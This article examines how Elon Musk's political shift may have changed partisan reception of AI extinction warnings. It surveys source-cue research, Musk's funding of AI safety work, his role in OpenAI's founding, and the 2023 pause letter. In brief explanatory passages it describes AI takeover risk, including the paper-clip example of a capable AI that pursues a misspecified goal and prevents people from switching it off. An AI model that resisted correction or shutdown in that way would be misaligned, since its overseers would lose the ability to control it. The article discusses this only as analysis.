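# Elon Musk as a right-coded voice on AI extinction risk

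## What it means for AI extinction risk to be coded by party

Elon Musk runs the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, controls the social network X and founded the AI company xAI. Since the early 2010s he has warned that advanced AI could end humanity. Over the same years he changed political sides and became a leading ally of Donald Trump. American voters often judge an idea by who holds it, so his change of side may have altered how Democrats and Republicans hear the warning. Whether it did is hard to test, because a public figure can affect several attitudes to AI at once and push them in different directions.

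### The claim and the argument for it

AI extinction risk is the claim that advanced AI could kill all humans or permanently take control from them. The basic argument is that AI companies are trying to build systems that outperform people at nearly every kind of thinking, and they may succeed, but nobody has a reliable way to give such a system the goals people want it to have. If its goals differ from theirs and it can out-plan them, people may be unable to correct it or switch it off.

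The step about goals is the least obvious. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) describe people who hold this view as worried that complicated human objectives are hard to specify in code. The standard example, which Axios repeats in *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield*, involves paper clips. Suppose engineers tell a very capable system to make as many paper clips as possible. Even without any hatred of people, the system has no reason to stop at the number anyone needs, or to leave people metal, electricity or the ability to turn it off.

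According to Bristow and colleagues, many specialists in AI ethics think uncontrollable AI is a negligible possibility for the foreseeable future, and complain that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from harms such as biased hiring software. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the disagreement by using language models to break the arguments of guests on Lex Fridman's interview podcast into separate premises. They found 106 pessimistic and 87 optimistic conclusions about existential risk.

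One of their comparisons is between the AI pioneer Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. LeCun argues that technological breakthroughs have always led to countermeasures, that people's own AI assistants will screen out manipulative AI as spam filters screen mail, and that new methods spread too fast for anyone to keep a decisive lead. Yampolskiy argues that permanently controlling a superintelligence would require writing the most complex software ever without bugs, and keeping it that way for a century or more while the system rewrites itself. He thinks a failure would leave no second chance. Both men regard extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do today, but they disagree about how fast AI will become more capable and whether people could recover from a failure.

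Neither man appeals to anything that Democrats and Republicans fight about. Koçak and colleagues found that the two sides of the debate on existential risk differ mainly in their forecasts and causal beliefs, and much less in their values. Podcast guests are not typical voters, so this is weak evidence about how the public reasons. But if the dispute is about forecasts, a gap in belief between the parties would need an explanation from outside the argument, and the obvious candidate is the people making it.

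### How a belief acquires a party

Partisan coding is the process by which people come to see a belief or policy as belonging to one party. It happens largely through source cues, meaning information about who holds a position, which people use to decide whether to hold it themselves. For example, someone with no view on a trade treaty may come to oppose it just because she hears that a senator she trusts does.

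Most voters start out knowing little about a new issue, including AI. *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy that found limited knowledge of AI. The paper also judges that AI had not yet become a strongly polarising issue in advanced democracies. Voters then learn which politicians and public figures hold which view, usually in passing and without the reasons, and move towards the figures on their own side or away from those on the other.

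The classic account of this is *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), by the political scientist John Zaller. According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, people rarely have fixed attitudes on specific issues. When asked for a preference, they construct one mostly from the ideas most salient to them at that moment, and they react critically to political messages only to the extent that they know about politics. Zaller's *What Nature and Origins Leaves Out* (2012) restated the book's central claim that citizens who face a confusing number of issues often take their opinions from the political figures they most trust. He meant mainly party leaders, but he also included recognised spokespeople of the left or right, such as the singer Bono and the radio host Rush Limbaugh. Musk would fit on that list. *Issue Evolution* (1989), by Edward Carmines and James Stimson, which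 Saunders cites in *AIPolitics 18*, similarly argues that elites drive change in the parties themselves.

Cues of this kind can link opinions that have no obvious logical connection, such as those on the Iraq war and global warming. Zaller looked at the best-informed quarter of registered voters in a 2008 survey. Of those who did not favour pulling out of Iraq, 89 percent also did not favour government action on global warming, compared with 37 percent of those who did favour pulling out. Zaller concedes that a pattern like this can't prove that people copy their leaders, since they might reach the same combination of views through their own values.

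Experiments give better evidence about the cause. Nicholson (2012), in *Polarizing Cues*, ran several around the 2008 presidential election; the American Journal of Political Science's *Polarizing Cues* (2014) describes the design in plain language. He asked people about immigration reform and housing foreclosures, on which Barack Obama and John McCain took the same positions. Participants were randomly assigned to read a description of the policy alone, or to read also that Obama or McCain supported it. An endorsement from their own party's candidate made neither Republicans nor Democrats more supportive than seeing no name, but one from the other party's candidate turned them against the policy. President Bush's name also moved only the opposing party. Nicholson then compared politicians' names with party labels, and concluded that the politicians, rather than the labels, polarise people.

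If Nicholson's finding applies to Musk, Democrats who come to see him as on the other side should take AI extinction risk less seriously, while Republicans' views should hardly change. It may not apply, because Nicholson tested two presidential nominees and a sitting president, and Musk leads no party. Nicholson also asked people which policies they supported, whereas "AI could kill everyone" is a belief about the world.

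Elites may also influence opinion less than the experiments suggest for other reasons. Zaller came to think that his book had overstated their power. Politicians often choose positions based partly on what the public already wants, so some apparent elite influence is really politicians following the public. Some opinions barely respond to leaders, and his American examples are racism, fear of communism and hatred of taxes. He also took seriously the political scientist Gabriel Lenz's finding that partisans who adopt their leaders' opinions give those opinions little weight when they vote.

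In the LessWrong post *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong*, garrison (2026) goes further, arguing that when an issue is popular enough, a partisan who embraces it makes himself look better and does the issue no harm. When the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders came out against Flock surveillance cameras, garrison recalls, many people on the right reposted him to say they couldn't stand him but agreed with him. This is an anecdote, whereas Nicholson has experiments, but the two could both be right about different kinds of opinion. If people form their view of AI danger on the spot, Musk can shift it. If they already hold it, as many Americans already feared communism, his endorsement will mostly change what they think of Musk.

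### What turns AI policy partisan

Voters take cues from politicians, so it matters how politicians come to divide over AI in the first place. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied this among American state legislators. They surveyed 129 of them in late 2021 and early 2022 and traced the passage of AI laws in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado. They identify four "partisan triggers":

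- how legislators define the problem
- which policy tool they propose
- who turns up to argue for or against it
- which existing area of policy the issue lands in, such as policing or consumer protection

The Idaho case is an example of the first of these. In 2019 a Republican legislator sponsored a bill on the algorithms that courts use to decide whom to release before trial. Supporters first argued that the algorithms could be racially biased, and met resistance. After they dropped the requirement that the tools be free of bias and argued only for transparency, a legislature with a large Republican majority passed the bill unanimously. In Colorado in 2021, by contrast, a bill on AI in insurance pricing became a fight between insurers and civil rights groups over racial discrimination, and passed on a party-line vote.

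In the survey, 65 percent of legislators thought it better to start regulating AI now than to wait, with no significant difference between the parties. The parties did differ on formal government regulation, which 67 percent of the Democrats favored, compared with 38 percent of the Republicans.

Jacobson and colleagues found that legislators cooperate more easily when they see a technology as creating a new problem than when they see it as worsening an old one that the parties already own. Neither party has much claim to human extinction as an issue, so on this account extinction risk has some natural protection from being coded by party. But they also argue that relying on advocates with partisan associations, such as civil rights groups and tech executives, can provoke the opposing coalition. Musk is a tech executive with a very strong partisan association, so his advocacy could have this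 effect.

Their evidence here is limited, because only about 2 percent of the legislators they invited took part and none of the laws they traced concerned extinction. They think the opportunity for bipartisanship has shrunk since 2022, as lobbyists became better organised and AI became linked to issues already associated with one party.

### Three ways for a voice to be right-coded

A voice or a belief is right-coded when people see it as belonging to the political right because of who says it, who hears it or how the speaker phrases it. The speaker, the audience and the wording often differ in their political associations, though people tend not to distinguish them.

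A warning about AI extinction risk may be right-coded because the speaker is on the right. When Musk, as an ally of Trump, repeats a warning he gave a decade earlier, his politics have changed, but the warning itself is no more conservative than before.

An argument about AI extinction risk may be coded as right-wing because its audience is on the right. In September 2026, The American Conservative's *Will Conservatives Constrain the Machines?* urged conservative readers to take the danger seriously. Someone who saw the argument only there could take it for a conservative one, whatever the author's politics.

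The content may also be framed in right-wing terms. The same essay appeals to conservatives' wariness of fast, radical change. Musk, by contrast, has led an effort, according to Axios, to make "AI safety" mean removing guardrails, the restrictions that stop a chatbot from producing content such as racist or antisemitic material. He connects this to extinction through his "woke AI" argument that an AI trained to follow progressive norms instead of the truth could come to harm humanity. Someone who has heard of AI safety only in this form would reasonably group it with other complaints about political correctness, even if a Democrat were speaking.

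Goedecke points out in *Many anti-AI arguments are conservative arguments* that most rhetoric against AI is left-coded, and that the big institutions behind it are labour unions and the progressive wing of the Democrats. But the arguments are often ones that conservatives have traditionally made, and he finds the sentiment against AI itself "surprisingly bipartisan".

The right is also divided. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026) distinguishes a "tech right", which wants to build AI quickly and beat China, from a populist right that distrusts large corporations, including those building AI. The Los Angeles Times' *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning* (2026) reports that Trump called the alarm about AI a hoax of the "Radical Left", an explicit source cue that codes the risk as left-wing. A Democrat who knows of the warning through Musk and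 a Republican who knows of it through Trump could each conclude that it is the other party's view.

### Four things that can carry a party label

People who say that "AI safety" has become partisan may have any of four things in mind:

- belief in the risk: whether a person thinks AI could kill everyone or take permanent control
- liking for AI and its makers: how a person feels about the technology, the companies and the people who run them
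- support for regulation: whether a person wants governments to restrict AI or slow it down
- the organised AI safety movement: the researchers, non-profits and donors who work on the problem

These can vary separately in practice. A September 2026 Politico poll, reported in The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), found the parties closer together on the danger of AI than on pausing its development. A commentator in Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn't Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* treats fear of extinction and opposition to data centers as separate forms of hostility to AI. The AI safety movement also has its own reputation. The American Conservative describes the White House testing the claim that effective altruism, a philosophical and charitable movement with close ties to AI safety research, is secretly behind all scepticism about AI. A voter could believe that claim and come to despise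 effective altruists, yet remain as frightened of AI as before. Gage's *The AI Factions* (2026) lists the AI safety camp separately from the left-wing and right-wing populists who also want to restrain the industry.

A person's belief in AI extinction risk, support for regulation and trust in AI safety groups can move in different directions. For example, a hypothetical Democrat named Carol, who dislikes Musk and has never thought much about AI, hears him say that AI might destroy humanity. She decides that this must be a sales pitch, so her belief in the risk falls. When she learns that he owns an AI company, she thinks worse of the whole industry. Her support for strict AI laws rises, mainly because she wants to restrain people like him. Later she reads that a non-profit working on AI safety once took his money, and she trusts the non-profit less. A pollster could conclude that Musk had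 helped or damaged the cause of AI safety, depending on whether the poll asked Carol only about regulation or only about extinction.

### Why Musk is a useful case

Most people who warn about AI extinction are researchers whom few voters could name, so their names give voters no party cue. Musk is one of the best-known people in the world, and he was warning about AI before the public associated him with the right. He changed sides publicly from 2022 onwards, which makes it possible to compare responses to the same man making broadly the same claim before and after the change. The comparison differs from Nicholson's, which looked at what happened when a politician's name was attached to a policy, because here the name stayed the same and the party associated with it changed.

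The change could have helped the message as well as hurt it. Bristow and colleagues borrow the term "surprising validators" for people who make one group's views understandable to another. An ally of Trump who owns an AI company and says that AI may kill everyone could be one for Republicans who would otherwise attribute the worry to the left.

Musk's political shift is a messy experiment because voters were not randomly assigned to hear from him and other things changed at the same time. He founded an AI company, which gave listeners a separate reason to doubt his motives, and he began to describe the danger in terms of "woke AI". OpenAI also released ChatGPT in late 2022, and millions of people formed an impression of AI by using it. Any of these changes could have affected opinion in either party, regardless of what voters thought of Musk's politics.

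## 2012–2021: Musk warns about AI and pays for safety research

### DeepMind and the quarrel with Larry Page

In 2012 Musk met Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, a London company that aimed to build computers that could learn and think like people. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, by Musk's biographer (Isaacson, 2023), describes their conversation in the canteen of Musk's rocket factory. Musk said he wanted to reach Mars so that human consciousness could survive a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats, because machines might surpass people and decide to dispose of them. Musk sat silent for almost a minute. He decided that Hassabis might be right, and invested $5 million in DeepMind so that he could monitor it. In June 2014 he gave CNBC much the same reason, saying he liked to "keep an eye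 on" AI (The Register, 2014).

Musk began to raise the risks of AI with his friend Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, and the two argued about them at one of Musk's birthday parties in California. Musk said that without safeguards AI might make humans irrelevant or extinct. Page replied that machines surpassing people would just be the next stage of evolution, and that a conscious machine would be worth as much as a conscious person. He called Musk a "specieist", someone biased in favour of his own species. Musk later gave a harsher account in his lawsuit against OpenAI, testifying that Page thought it would be fine for AI to wipe out all humans so long as the AI survived, according to Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*.

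This dispute was largely about values, whereas most disputes about extinction risk are about forecasts. Both men thought machines might overtake people, but they disagreed about whether that would be bad.

Isaacson dates the party to 2013. Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) spoke to two of the guests and date it to July 2015 in *Ego, fear and money*. The date matters because Musk told the court that OpenAI exists because Page called him a specieist, according to *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people* (Roytburg, 2026). In 2015 the insult would have come a few months before OpenAI's founding, but if Page said it in 2013, Musk waited more than two years and other events must have mattered too. Musk and Page often argued about AI, so the accounts may have merged several quarrels into one.

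Musk and a fellow investor, Luke Nosek, tried to raise the money to stop Google from buying DeepMind, a purchase announced in January 2014. Musk told Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry". *Book review*, a LessWrong post about a history of DeepMind, concludes that Hassabis preferred Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Google paid $650 million and accepted two conditions: a ban on military use and an independent board to oversee DeepMind's most advanced technology. Musk joined the board, which met once, at SpaceX. He concluded that it was worthless.

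By then Musk feared that nobody would be able to control AI, which was a reason to slow it down. He also feared that Page would control it, and that gave him a reason to build it first.

### The warnings of 2014 to 2018

Musk raised the subject publicly in August 2014 in two tweets, which *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduces. In the first, he recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about what could happen if machines became far more intelligent than people, and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In the second, he hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system, so he meant that humanity's only role might be to switch on its successor.

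Bostrom had been writing about threats to human survival since the early 2000s, and Musk has often echoed him. In 2022 Musk reposted a link to one of Bostrom's papers and commented that it was likely the most important paper ever written. But according to an article in the Deccan Herald, Bostrom said Musk seemed to follow no particular school and to reach his own conclusions.

Musk gave his best-known warning on 24 October 2014 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in reply to an audience question. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) reported that he guessed AI was humanity's "biggest existential threat" and said he increasingly favoured some national and international oversight. He then compared AI developers to the man in stories who summons a demon and wrongly believes his pentagram and holy water will control it. This vivid comparison is a little misleading, because the paper-clip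 machine has the wrong goal but isn't evil like a demon.

In July 2017 Musk told the National Governors Association that car accidents, plane crashes, faulty drugs and bad food harm some individuals, but AI is a "fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization" (Pastis, 2023, *Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’*). He therefore wanted governments to regulate AI before it did harm. Regulators usually act after a product has hurt people, which works when society survives the early failures and can learn from them. That approach would fail if society did not survive the first serious failure of AI.

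The following month he tweeted that AI posed "vastly more risk than North Korea". In September he tweeted that competition between countries for AI superiority was the most likely cause of a third world war. At the South by Southwest festival in March 2018, he again called AI more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

### The $10 million gift

In January 2015 Musk attended a conference in Puerto Rico held by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit founded the year before to work on extreme risks from technology. The founders of DeepMind and research leaders from Facebook, IBM and Microsoft signed an FLI letter calling for work to keep AI robust and beneficial. Musk then pledged $10 million to FLI, his first gift to it. Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) carried the announcement, in which he explained that leading researchers were calling AI safety important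 and that he agreed with them.

FLI gave out the money through an open competition, according to Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. Small teams and individuals could apply for project grants, and others could apply to found a research centre on policy and forecasting. AI experts reviewed the first round of proposals, FLI invited the better ones into a second round, and a panel made the final choices in late June. FLI could spend up to $6 million of Musk's money on this first wave, but had to spread it evenly over three years, which made short projects hard to fund. Open Philanthropy thought that good proposals would miss out, so it contributed $1,186,000.

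Nearly 300 applicants competed and 37 projects won, sharing about $7 million, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). FLI kept the remaining $4 million for whichever areas turned out most promising. Three projects tried to get AI systems to learn what people want by observing their behaviour, so that nobody would have to write it all down. Benja Fallenstein, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worked on keeping the interests of superintelligent systems aligned with human values.

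Much of the rest had little to do with extinction. Manuela Veloso at Carnegie Mellon studied how AI systems could explain their decisions, and Michael Webb at Stanford studied the economic effects of AI. Heather Roff received $136,000 to study how people could keep meaningful control of AI weapons, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI*.

In the same announcement, $1.5 million went towards a joint Oxford and Cambridge research centre, leaving an average of about $150,000 for each of the other projects. These sums were small compared with the $650 million Google had paid for DeepMind, but they made a difference because the field was so small. The University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) predicted that the grant would make Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, which has since closed, the world's largest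 institute working on technical and policy responses to smarter-than-human AI.

Open Philanthropy considered the competition the first formal call for proposals in AI safety, and its grants the first explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on the subject. FLI's president, the physicist Max Tegmark, said that all earlier investment had gone into making AI systems more intelligent (Malay Mail, 2015). The grants therefore gave university researchers a reason to take up a subject that had offered them almost no money.

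The grants may have missed some of the most relevant work. FLI told finalists that requests below $100,000 had a better chance, and Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets drove away strong applicants from leading institutions. It also noticed that few of the winners worked on deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data, which was later used to build ChatGPT. Open Philanthropy's criticisms are more persuasive than its praise, because it had helped fund the programme and FLI's staff reviewed its write-up before publication.

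### Founding and leaving OpenAI

Musk says he also tried to persuade the government to act. He met President Obama alone in May 2015, explained the danger and suggested regulation. "Obama got it," he told Isaacson, but he came away believing Obama would do nothing. The evidence for Musk's account is thin. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt asked Musk at the 2026 trial whether anyone else had ever claimed the meeting was about AI safety.

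Musk then turned to Sam Altman, who ran a technology incubator. Over dinner they decided that the world would be safer with many independent AI systems than with a few controlled by big corporations, because the many would act as checks on one another. They agreed to start a non-profit laboratory that would share its software. Musk compared the idea to Linux, the free operating system that no single company controls.

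OpenAI announced its founding on 11 December 2015, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs (OpenAI 2015). Its stated goal was to advance AI in the way most likely to benefit humanity, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In the announcement, OpenAI warned that human-level AI could badly damage society "if built or used incorrectly", but did not mention extinction.

The founders said that a group of donors had committed $1 billion. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wrote to them that they needed a much bigger number "to avoid sounding hopeless", and promised to cover whatever the others didn't provide. OpenAI (2024) published this email after Musk sued, and put his donations at less than $45 million and everyone else's at more than $90 million. Musk had claimed in 2023 that he gave $100 million. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive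 Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* (2026) reports that he testified in April 2026 to giving $38 million "in strict monetary terms", and added that he had also contributed his ideas and reputation. The $38 million is less than 4 percent of the $1 billion announced.

In 2017 the founders realised they needed billions of dollars of computing power, more than they could expect to raise in donations, and began to plan a for-profit company. OpenAI says that Musk wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and the job of chief executive, and that he stopped his funding during the negotiations. He then proposed merging OpenAI into Tesla. When the others refused, he said OpenAI had no chance of success and left in February 2018. According to OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026), Altman testified that the other founders thought no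 single person should control artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do anything a human mind can.

Musk told the jury that his majority stake would have shrunk quickly as investors joined, and that he had lost trust in his partners, who he thought wanted as much of the company as possible. Both sides had a stake in the verdict, but Metz and colleagues had published a similar account of an attempted takeover before the lawsuit began, based on four people who knew about it. Musk probably did seek control.

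### Whether OpenAI sped up the race

Some safety researchers thought that founding OpenAI was a mistake. If the danger is that companies may build AI before anyone knows how to control it, another well-funded laboratory adds to that danger by making its rivals hurry to keep up. Soon after the launch, Bostrom raised the related worry that openly published research can leave competitors closer together, and a laboratory with rivals just behind it can't easily pause for safety work.

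The founders replied that someone would build advanced AI anyway, so it mattered who did. According to Maureen Dowd's Vanity Fair profile, *Elon Musk’s Billion-Dollar Crusade to Stop the A.I. Apocalypse* (2017), Musk thought it was better to try to build it first and share it than to leave it hidden in the hands of a technological or governmental elite. DeepMind's founders had also believed that they were well placed to guard against the risks because they understood them.

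This is a decent answer to the fear that Page would control AI, but a much weaker answer to the fear that nobody would control it, because each additional system is another chance to lose control. Checks and balances work only if people can keep at least some powerful systems on their side. The plan also relied on OpenAI sharing its work, but in an email that OpenAI published, its research director, Ilya Sutskever, told Musk that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI, and Musk replied "Yup".

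Later events mostly support the critics. OpenAI took $1 billion from Microsoft in 2019. Dario Amodei, who had helped Open Philanthropy review the FLI applications, thought OpenAI was becoming too commercial, and in 2021 he and about 15 others founded a third laboratory, Anthropic. When OpenAI released ChatGPT in 2022, Google rushed out its own chatbot. OpenAI's founders had hoped to restrain Google, and there is little sign that they did, though Google might have moved just as fast without OpenAI.

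### Musk's politics before 2022, and who objected to the warnings

In these years Musk was not clearly aligned with either party. He gave money to politicians in both, and has said that he voted for Obama, for Hillary Clinton in 2016 and for Joe Biden in 2020. Nobody can verify these votes, and he made some of these statements later, while explaining why he had turned against the Democrats.

His dealings with Trump were brief. Dowd's profile in Vanity Fair (2017) notes that in December 2016 he attended a meeting between technology leaders and the president-elect, which the investor Peter Thiel helped to arrange. He joined two of Trump's business advisory councils and resigned from both in June 2017, when Trump announced that the United States would leave the Paris climate agreement. When he gave his speech to the governors six weeks later, anyone judging him by his latest political act would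 have placed him closer to the Democrats.

The press rarely judged him that way and instead treated him as an eccentric inventor. Pasick likened him to the comic-book hero Tony Stark, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk* said his prominence as an entrepreneur made the warning harder to dismiss. Fortune (2015) grouped him with the physicist Stephen Hawking and Bill Gates. When OpenAI launched, MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) listed as backers both Thiel and Reid Hoffman, who within a year were supporting Trump and Clinton respectively.

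Reporters who doubted Musk mostly found the subject far-fetched. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* (2015) described him as donating to help save the world, "or so he thinks". Tegmark complained that the Terminator films distracted people from the real problems, though Musk himself had brought up Terminator on CNBC. The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to ‘summoning the demon’* expected the controversy to come from computer scientists.

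Some of the strongest opposition came from his own industry. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, called talk of AI doomsday irresponsible in July 2017. Dowd described Musk's call for government oversight as "anathema to Silicon Valley", in a passage that ArtsJournal's *Why Elon Musk And Other Big Thinkers Are Worried About The Threat* reprinted. In the passage's only partisan remark, Dowd joked at Trump's expense that Musk had named AI as the biggest threat to humanity, but that was "pre-Trump".

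Politicians had less to say. Doug Ducey, the Republican governor of Arizona, told Musk at the governors' meeting that he was surprised to hear him suggest regulation before anyone knew exactly what they were dealing with. Ducey had cut regulations for much of his time in office, so he would probably have said the same to a Republican.

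## 2022–2023: The pause letter, the turn to the right and the founding of xAI

### Musk joins the Republicans

By the end of 2021, Musk was quarrelling with Democrats over economic policy. *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (Alexander, 2022) reports that he sparred with Senators Bernie Sanders and Elizabeth Warren over inequality and a proposed wealth tax. He also opposed President Biden's main spending plan, and in January 2022 he called Biden "a damp sock puppet in human form", as Fortune (2022) reported.

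Musk announced his change of party in a tweet on 18 May 2022, which CTV News reproduced. He wrote that he had voted for Democrats because they were "(mostly) the kindness party", but that they had become "the party of division & hate" and he would now vote Republican. He had already agreed to buy Twitter and said he would lift its ban on Donald Trump. *Elon Musk says he’ll vote Republican* (McHale and Parker, 2022) treated the tweet as a switch of party, but Musk was still hedging. In June he said he was considering a "Super Moderate Super PAC", a campaign fund for centrists from all parties.

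Musk took over Twitter on 27 October 2022. Eleven days later, on the eve of the midterm elections, he advised independent voters to choose a Republican Congress. He said that shared power limits the excesses of both parties and that the president was a Democrat. Scroll.in's *Elon Musk endorses Republicans in US midterm elections* called him the first head of a major social media company to endorse a party before an American election. Biden had complained the week before that Twitter "spews lies all across the world" (Fortune, 2022). That November Musk restored Trump's account, and in May 2023 he hosted a Twitter event where Ron DeSantis launched his campaign for the Republican presidential nomination.

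Musk's stated reasons for switching had nothing to do with AI, but the timing matters because OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six months after he announced the switch. People who first thought seriously about AI because of ChatGPT had never heard Musk warn about it as a Democratic voter. A comparison of before and after the switch therefore works only for people who had noticed his earlier warnings.

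### What the pause letter asked for

OpenAI released GPT-4, the successor to the model behind ChatGPT, on 14 March 2023. The Future of Life Institute's pause letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), is dated 22 March and became public a week later. It asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause had to include every important developer, and outsiders had to be able to verify it. If the labs couldn't agree on this quickly, the letter said, governments should impose a moratorium. Labs could continue other research and keep selling their existing products.

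FLI wanted the labs to spend the six months writing shared safety rules with independent experts. Outside auditors would then check under those rules that new systems were "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". FLI also wanted governments to set up AI regulators, track large concentrations of computing power, make developers liable for harm and fund safety research. It also asked for watermarks, hidden marks that identify text or images as machine-made.

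FLI justified all this by arguing that the labs were racing to build systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". It quoted OpenAI's statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and replied, "That point is now." It asked whether people should let machines flood the world with propaganda, and whether they should automate away all the jobs, develop minds that might replace humanity, or risk losing control of civilisation. The main text doesn't mention extinction, though the last two questions come close.

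Another line in the letter reads oddly beside Musk's signature. FLI wrote that such decisions "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders".

More than 1,800 people had signed by 31 March, and the total eventually reached 31,810. Signatories included Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, historian Yuval Noah Harari, 2020 Democratic presidential candidate Andrew Yang and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Yoshua Bengio, Mila's founder and one of the most respected researchers in deep learning, also signed, according to Mila's *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*. Some names were fake. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) explained in its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023) that someone had shared the letter before its planned release, and that pranksters had added people who never signed.

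Without Musk's name attached, readers of that list would not have guessed that the letter came from the right. If anything, the requests for new regulators, liability rules and public money would have made them think it came from the left.

### The Musk Foundation's money and the "Musk-backed" label

After the $10 million gift of 2015, the next large sum from Musk on record came in 2021, when the Musk Foundation gave FLI $4 million. Alexander found the payment in a tax filing and noted that Musk was an adviser to FLI. The gift was larger than FLI's total assets at the start of that year, which were $2.4 million according to Bordelon (2024), in *The little-known AI group that got $660 million*.

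In May 2021, however, Vitalik Buterin, the inventor of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave FLI an amount of Shiba Inu, a joke currency, that turned out to be worth $665.8 million. That was about 166 times what the Musk Foundation gave FLI that year. Even with the 2015 gift included, Musk's $14 million is about 2 percent of Buterin's donation.

Few reporters knew this when the pause letter came out. In 2021 FLI had announced a grant programme funded with Buterin's money, but it disclosed the size of his gift in a 2023 European Union filing that, according to Bordelon, hardly anyone noticed. On 31 March Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* described the Musk Foundation as FLI's primary donor. Reuters later corrected this to "a major donor" but kept the headline.

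The Swedish magazine Expo had already called FLI "Elon Musk-funded" in a headline in January 2023, before the pause letter. Expo reported that FLI had offered $100,000 to a foundation linked to Nya Dagbladet, a far-right online newspaper. FLI replied that it had withdrawn the offer after looking into the newspaper and had never paid anything. It also called the mention of Musk misleading, saying he was one of many supporters and had no say in its grants.

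"Musk-backed" was accurate, since Musk had signed the letter and given FLI money, but it was a poor guide to who was responsible for the letter. FLI's staff wrote it in consultation with Bengio, Russell and the heads of several non-profits, and the other signatories learned of it only when FLI asked them to sign. "Bengio-backed" would have been more informative. Musk's name was probably more useful for getting attention, and the headline of the launch-day report in Fortune (2023) put him first among more than 1,100 signatories. The Future of Life Institute newsletter that week listed Bengio first among the letter's supporters.

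The headline shows only that an editor thought Musk was the most interesting thing about the letter. To find out whether the label put readers off, someone would have to show people the same article with and without Musk's name, as Nicholson did with policies and politicians.

FLI has since distanced itself somewhat from Musk's business. In *Finances*, it calls Buterin "our largest donor by far" and says it takes no money from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence. It names two of them, Anthropic and SpaceXAI, as xAI has been called since SpaceX acquired it in 2026.

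### The case against the letter

FLI cited 12 pieces of research to support its claim that AI systems "with human-competitive intelligence" pose profound risks. Four of the researchers objected, either when they saw the letter or when Reuters asked them. Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender had co-written "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a well-known paper arguing that large language models string words together without understanding them and reproduce the prejudices in their training data. Bender called some of the letter's claims "unhinged". Shiri Dori-Hacohen of the University of Connecticut had argued that today's AI could worsen dangers such as nuclear war and climate change, and said it didn't need human-level intelligence to do so.

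FLI's president, Max Tegmark, replied that a citation means only that the cited authors support that one sentence. This doesn't fully answer the complaint, because the sentence was about systems with human-competitive intelligence, and "Stochastic Parrots" is best known for denying that language models have such intelligence. The paper would support the claim that these systems are dangerous, but for a reason that conflicts with the rest of the letter.

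Mitchell's larger objection was to the letter's priorities. She said it presented questionable ideas as given, in a way that benefited FLI's supporters, and that "ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have". FLI replied that it was also worried about discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power, and had supported laws against them. The letter partly supports this reply, since its list of worries begins with propaganda and jobs. But it called for a pause only in training the most powerful systems, which would not help someone who had already been refused a loan by an existing algorithm.

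This criticism came mostly from people who study racism and sexism in technology, subjects that Democrats care about more than Republicans do. If Democrats later became less receptive to talk of extinction, they could have been following these researchers rather than reacting to Musk.

Dori-Hacohen's complaint was the only one Reuters collected that was directly about Musk's conduct. She thought it "pretty rich" that he had signed a letter warning about propaganda, because civil society groups had reported a rise in misinformation on Twitter since he bought it. Twitter was also about to charge researchers for access to its data, and this change had already disrupted her work. She didn't mention his party, but his purchase of Twitter had given her a reason to distrust him on this subject that she would not have had a year earlier.

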